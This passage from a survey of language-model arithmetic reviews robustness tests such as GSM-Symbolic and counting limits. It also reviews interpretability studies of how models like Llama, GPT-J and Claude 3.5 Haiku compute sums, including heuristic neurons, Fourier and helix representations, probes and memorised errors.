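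They also reported that changing only the names and numbers lowered accuracy. Much of the criticism concerns this smaller effect. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, found no statistically significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Three did worse on the new versions and one did better. Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that a published template set the number of toys between 100 and 500, whereas the original question had 62, so the new arithmetic could be harder.

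Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and found a significant change in eight. The new questions tended to contain larger numbers, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

Neither reply explains the effect of irrelevant remarks. Długosz and colleagues did not test them, and Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse with them.

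Another objection is that some of the remarks might be relevant. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer ignores the donation, but both o1 models subtracted it. A person might do the same, assuming that whoever set the question mentioned the donation for a reason. This objection applies less to the kiwi question.

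*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026) repeated the test with newer models to examine this objection. It used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new questions with irrelevant remarks, because the original ones were not public. Accuracy again dropped sharply on the full set. GPT-5.5 then checked each remark and judged only 117 to be truly irrelevant. On those questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most two percentage points, a drop too small to distinguish from zero.

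Ambiguity therefore probably explains much of the original drop, but the filter may also have removed remarks that were not ambiguous. A language model did the filtering, and it may have kept the remarks that the tested models also ignore easily. Some of the rejected remarks, such as "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", seem irrelevant to a human reader. A less strict check by Claude Opus kept 36% of the remarks, and there was still no clear drop. Having people solve the same questions would provide a better standard.

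Smaller models still have trouble with irrelevant sentences. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that models trained to reason in writing lost 14 to 20 percentage points when distracting sentences were added to maths problems, while other models lost up to 41. The best of them, Qwen 3-8B, averaged 71%. Sentences about people or things related to the subject of the question caused the most errors. The reasoning models also wrote about five times as much text, so part of their advantage required more computation.

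### One problem with different numbers

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) used an even simpler problem: if Alice has N brothers and M sisters, how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The number of brothers is irrelevant, and the answer is M + 1 because Alice is also his sister.

They tried four combinations of small numbers, with at least 30 attempts at each. GPT-4 averaged 48%, but it was almost always right on one combination and almost always wrong on another. The models did well on simpler parts of the problem, when asked how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total, which is also M + 1.

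Random slips do not easily explain such swings, since the calculation is equally easy each time. But the combinations changed N and M together, so the results do not show whether the models were reacting to N, the irrelevant number. Varying N alone would test that directly. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their problems lack variety.

Models that reason in writing did better, though many still gave varied results. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% on a version about friends instead of siblings, despite scoring 97% on MATH-500, a set of much harder problems. The results for o1-preview and o3-mini varied little. All the models date from 2023 to early 2025.

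Training on one version of the problem can hide the weakness. After Nezhurina and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the original problem, it solved most versions with new numbers and a version with Bob in place of Alice. It failed again when both Alice and Bob appeared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released after the original problem became public, showed the same pattern. The researchers suspect that the problem was in its training data, but they could not check.

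### Models of 2026

None of these studies repeats the tests with swapped sums or replaced digits on a model released in 2026. The closest recent test is about counting. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan asked 126 versions of language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, how many times a symbol occurred in a list such as "a, a, a", without letting them use tools.

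The lists started at around 32 items and grew until the average error reached 5% of the length. Every model's limit was far below the length of text it could accept, though newer models often had higher limits. Answers were accurate up to the limit, then jumped to round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when these were far from the true count.

The count should stay the same if every "a" becomes an "x". But for several models, changing the character or the separator changed the limit, sometimes even when the number of symbols the model had to process changed little. Dai and Fan conclude that the models have no abstract counter and instead use a limited series of internal states, much like counting on fingers. The effect of the character is stronger evidence for this than the limit itself, because a fully abstract counter would not depend on what it was counting. A model with a general counting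 rule could also reach a limit by running out of working memory.

Versions of a model that reasoned in writing often produced several times as much text as versions of the same model that didn't, but did only slightly better or even worse. The prompt asked for a single number as the answer, so the results may not apply to a model told to number each item as it goes.

Tools change what such a test measures. Długosz and colleagues asked eight older models to write a short program for each word problem, which a computer then ran. With this method, larger numbers no longer made a significant difference to accuracy. A program that adds two whole numbers gives the same result in either order, so a model that relies on such a program gets commutativity from the tool. The model still has to write the right program, and an irrelevant sentence could mislead it at that stage.

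AI systems also solved open problems in mathematics in 2026, and the proof-checking program Lean verified some of the proofs. A valid proof applies each law only where it holds, so Lean would reject one that swapped two factors whose order matters. Such proofs show that AI systems can use general rules correctly in long arguments about new problems, which is difficult to reconcile with the view that they only repeat familiar solutions. But a proof is a single successful output, often selected with the help of a checker, and does not show that a model's own answers are commutative for every pair of numbers. A system could prove that a + b = b + a and still occasionally give different answers when it adds the same two numbers in a different order.

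## How large language models add

Researchers have also looked inside pretrained language models as they add. Most of these models have six to eight billion parameters and public weights. In most of the experiments, the model reads each number as a single symbol and must answer immediately with a single symbol.

Large language models compute several partial facts about a sum, such as its rough size and its last digit, which together identify one number. Some researchers conclude that the models use a collection of heuristics, and others that they use an algorithm based on trigonometry, but the evidence fits something between the two.

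### Many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models, chiefly Llama 3 8B. They used activation patching to find which components affect the answer. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the "=" sign, and MLP layers in the second half of the model then raise the score of the correct answer.

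Each operation needs only about 200 neurons in each of these 16 layers, or roughly 1.5% of the neurons in a layer. The researchers plotted how strongly each neuron responded to every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed simple patterns. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers is in a certain range. No single neuron identifies the answer. For 226 − 68, the first neuron raises the scores of 31 numbers, and many other neurons slightly raise the score of the correct answer, 158.

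The researchers defined a set of such patterns by hand and matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one. A match required an overlap of about 60% between the problems that activated a neuron most and those the pattern predicted, so the labels are approximate.

These patterns affect the model's accuracy. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that type's rule applied, and by less on other problems. The researchers also used each problem's numbers and answer to predict which neurons it would depend on. Switching those off harmed performance far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

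Llama 3 8B had more relevant neurons, on average, for problems it got wrong than for problems it got right, but on the problems it got wrong, those neurons together raised the correct answer's score slightly less. Public snapshots taken during Pythia-6.9B's training show that the heuristics built up gradually. Nikankin and colleagues found no earlier mechanism that the heuristics replaced, whereas in small networks that grok, a later mechanism replaces memorised answers.

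### Numbers as waves

Remainders and rough sizes can also be described as waves. A wave that repeats every ten numbers has the same value for all numbers ending in 5, while a very long wave separates small numbers from large ones.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260, and it got 99.7% of the held-out sums right. They then removed waves from the outputs of its layers, either the short ones, with periods of about ten or less, or the longer ones. The table shows the model's accuracy after each removal.

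| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the MLP layers, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Without short waves in the attention layers, they were off by less than 6. The model also needs short waves because a long wave on its own barely separates the correct answer from its neighbours.

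The short waves came from pretraining. GPT-2-XL's number embeddings already contained waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. When trained on addition from random weights, the same architecture developed no such waves, scored 94.4% and was often off by one. GPT-2-small scored 54% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs when it started with fixed embeddings from a pretrained model. The pretrained embeddings therefore supplied structure that these networks did not learn from addition alone.

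Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers up to 99. They describe a model's activity for a number a with nine values: a itself, plus the cosine and sine of its angle on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a helix, because the number rises along a line as it goes round the circles. In 36 + 59, adding the angles gives:

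| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | ends in 95 |

The value that rises along the line distinguishes 95 from 195.

To test this description, the researchers replaced GPT-J's activity for the first number with the nine values and measured how much this raised the score of the correct answer. The score rose by 7.2, compared with 8.3 using the model's actual activity and 6.1 using a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

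In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after the method of adding angles in small networks. Their experiments support their description of the inputs and outputs of the step that combines the two sets of angles, but they could not isolate the step itself, so the trigonometry remains a hypothesis. The helix for the sum had less influence on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

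Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, used probes and interventions to argue that models represent each digit on its own circle. The circle for the last digit is the same as a circle with period 10, but the circle for the tens digit differs from one with period 100. The numbers 39 and 40 are 3.6° apart on the period-100 circle and 36° apart on the tens-digit circle.

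### Rough size and last digit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They replaced its MLP layers with an approximation made of features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable pattern. They then mapped which features influenced which others on a single prompt and called the result an attribution graph.

The graph for 36 + 59 contains several parallel paths. On one, features for the rough size of the two numbers activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a sum near 92. On another, features for a 6 and a 9 as last digits activate a feature for that combination, which leads to a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95.

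This method needs no carrying, and it gives the right answer whenever the rough estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. If the estimate is further off, the last digit will still be right, but the answer will be wrong by a multiple of 10. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made errors of this kind in Zhou and colleagues' tests, though nobody outside OpenAI could examine those models' internals to find the cause.

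An attribution graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested its predictions on the original. When they reversed the features for the 6 in 36, the rough-size path stayed mostly intact and the answer changed to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Reversing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The two paths are partly separate, but an intervention does not always change the answer as expected.

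The features for combinations such as 6 and 9 are there for a mathematical reason. Suppose that a unit adds a contribution u(a) from the first number to a contribution v(b) from the second, and becomes active when the total is positive. Such a unit cannot detect only the sums equal to 5, because

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)].

If the unit is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one bracket on the right must be positive too. The unit is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A network of such units needs an intermediate step between reading the two numbers and recognising their sum.

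Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the feature for 6 and 9 in texts that contain no plus sign. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, so the year of that volume is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature helped the model predict that year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to work out when an observation would end. This is evidence that the model generalises across settings, although the numbers were short.

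When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph showed no such procedure. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and it may have learned to add in a different way. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it reached the answer.

### The same neurons for numbers and months

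Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition to find the month six months after August. It treats August as 8, calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Although the model represents the months as points on a circle, it does not use that circle to add modulo 12.

They tested this by copying part of the model's activity from one prompt to another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying from a question about months into an ordinary sum produced the predicted total in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. This second test also worked in 63% of cases where the model had answered the question about months incorrectly. In those cases, it had often added correctly but failed to turn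 a total such as 30 into a month.

Much of the calculation takes place in layer 18, mainly in 28 neurons. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other MLP neurons reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the model also uses some or all of them in tasks involving months, weekdays and hours. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Without those two, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

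Small networks trained only on modular addition learn waves that fit their modulus. Llama instead reuses waves suited to ordinary decimal numbers, then converts the result. This reuse has limits, since the model could not do explicit modular arithmetic with 7, 12 or 24, even though it handles those cycles in questions about weekdays, months and hours. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and caution that others may work differently.

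### Between an algorithm and heuristics

The disagreement is partly about terminology. If a neuron responds to even sums, Nikankin and colleagues would say it implements a heuristic, while Zhou and colleagues would describe it as a wave with period 2. The two descriptions also cover some of the same models. Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as did Kantamneni and Tegmark.

A collection of partial rules can also be reliable. The last digit of a sum and an estimate that is off by less than 5 always determine the sum, so a model that computed both correctly for every pair of numbers would have an exact algorithm, even if no single neuron carried it out. Real models compute them only approximately. Llama 3.1 8B got 98% of two-number sums up to 99 + 99 right, while GPT-J got 80.5%.

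Waves describe only part of how these models represent numbers. Some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, a pattern that does not fit a short list of periods. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix described GPT-J's activity less well than the statistical summary did.

These mechanisms differ from the school algorithm mainly in having no step that a model could repeat for every column. They explain how a model can add two numbers it has never seen together, but not how it could add numbers of any length. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read digits one at a time may work differently.

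### Whether the two numbers are treated alike

Adding angles gives the same result in either order, and order doesn't affect a neuron that responds only to the sum. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for 6 and 9 responds whichever number comes first. These parts of the mechanism are commutative without a separate rule for swapping the numbers.

Other parts of the model depend on the order of the numbers. For example, a neuron that responds when the first number is even will respond to 36 + 59 but not to 59 + 36. The model gives the same answer in both orders only if the effects of many such neurons balance out, as they can in a small MLP.

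Each of the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama takes two readings of the model's activity and multiplies them, which gets round the limit on units that only add. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 use one reading for the starting point and the other for the number of steps. One neuron, for example, responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5. It responds differently to "six hours after 15:00" and "fifteen hours after 06:00", although both lead to 21:00. On ordinary sums, both readings in all 28 neurons depend on both numbers, but not necessarily in the same way.

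In *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs* (2025), Kvinge, Coda and colleagues examined how far language models represent operations such as addition and multiplication as mathematicians understand them. To test for commutativity, they measured the cosine similarity between a model's activity for the two orders, such as a + b and b + a, a test that Kvinge and colleagues later used on small networks. The 2025 paper's results were mixed across the properties it covered. The models encoded a good deal of information, such as which numbers divide a and b in a × b, but the representations "tended to be local in nature and lack robustness".

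As with the small networks, similar activity for the two orders of a sum could simply reflect their shared numbers and answer, and a difference would not rule out a commutative method. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained probes on Llama 3 8B Instruct to tell whether the first number was larger than, smaller than or equal to the second. A probe trained on two-digit numbers was nearly 100% accurate on four-digit ones by layer 14. The model still represents the order of the numbers at that depth, but may not use this information to calculate the sum.

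### What probes can and cannot show

Yan used further probes to divide addition into four stages, according to when each kind of information becomes readable:

1. The form of the sum, including the order of the numbers, by about layer 14.
2. The carries and the total, by about layer 19.
3. The individual digits of the total, after about layer 28.
4. The answer itself, which first becomes the model's top candidate somewhere between layers 23 and 31.

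For the last stage, Yan used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see what answer the model would give if it stopped there.

The order of the middle stages may depend on how Yan set up the tests. The probes for the total had to distinguish ten neighbouring values, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in their last digit. A probe that succeeds at this by layer 19 is in effect detecting the last digit, yet the probes for digits levelled off about nine layers later.

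Finding a carry with a probe does not show that the model adds by carrying. The ones column produces a carry exactly when the last digit of the sum is smaller than the last digit of the first number, as in 36 + 59 = 95, where 5 is smaller than 6. A model that found the last digit and the rough size of the sum separately, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, would therefore hold enough information for a probe to detect a carry, even if the model never used one.

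A probe can also learn to do part of the calculation itself. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) investigated where a small transformer computes the first digit of a four-digit sum. The first digits of the two numbers nearly determine that digit, so a probe that could read both would score well by learning which result each pair usually gives. They therefore used the logit lens, which involves no training.

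Interventions are stronger evidence that the model uses the information, because changing information it doesn't use would leave its answers the same. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find waves in ordinary sums, then changed the model's activity along the same directions in questions about months. Changing a total of 7 to 6, for example, should change the model's answer from July to June. Its answers generally shifted as predicted.

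But Feucht and colleagues had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that the model also relies on other information. An intervention can show that a description captures something the model uses without showing that the description is complete. Nikankin and colleagues, and separately Kantamneni and Tegmark, supported their accounts with successful interventions on the same models.

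### Memorised errors on top of a general method

A model can have a general method for addition and still give memorised answers to particular sums. Du and colleagues showed this with small transformers trained from random weights on 40,000 four-digit sums, 5% of which had wrong answers. Every digit of each wrong answer was incorrect, so the transformers could learn these answers only by memorising them.

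At first the network gave the correct first digit for nearly all of these sums, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. It began to memorise the wrong answers after about 5,000 steps. By the end of training, it reproduced them almost perfectly and was still almost perfect on new sums. In grokking, by contrast, networks memorise their training examples before they generalise.

The general method kept running after the network had memorised the errors. One layer before the end, the logit lens showed the correct first digit for about 50% of the corrupted sums and the memorised digit for only 10%. In the last layer, it showed the correct digit for about 0% and the memorised digit for about 100%. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the network completed the correct sum almost perfectly. The usual patterns of some neurons in the later layers had shifted slightly to fit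 the wrong answers.

In a second task, the network had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong answers in the training data. When the researchers removed information about who the mentor was from the network's activity, it became worse at recalling the memorised wrong answers. These answers therefore depended on the steps of the general method, because a simple store of questions and answers would not need that information.

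A network with a general method of addition can still violate commutativity if it has memorised a wrong answer. Suppose the network has memorised 7143 as the answer to 3012 + 2473, which is really 5485. There are 16 million possible ordered pairs, so the reversed sum is almost certainly not in the training data. If the network answers the reversed sum correctly, it violates commutativity for that pair. Yan and colleagues took such violations in language models as a sign of pattern matching, but a memorised exception could produce them too.

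Du and colleagues' networks would also suit the commutativity test suggested earlier, which was to give a network a new answer for a sum in one order and check its answer in the other. These networks have already memorised about 2,000 wrong answers, so running them on the reversed sums would show whether each error depends on the order of the numbers.
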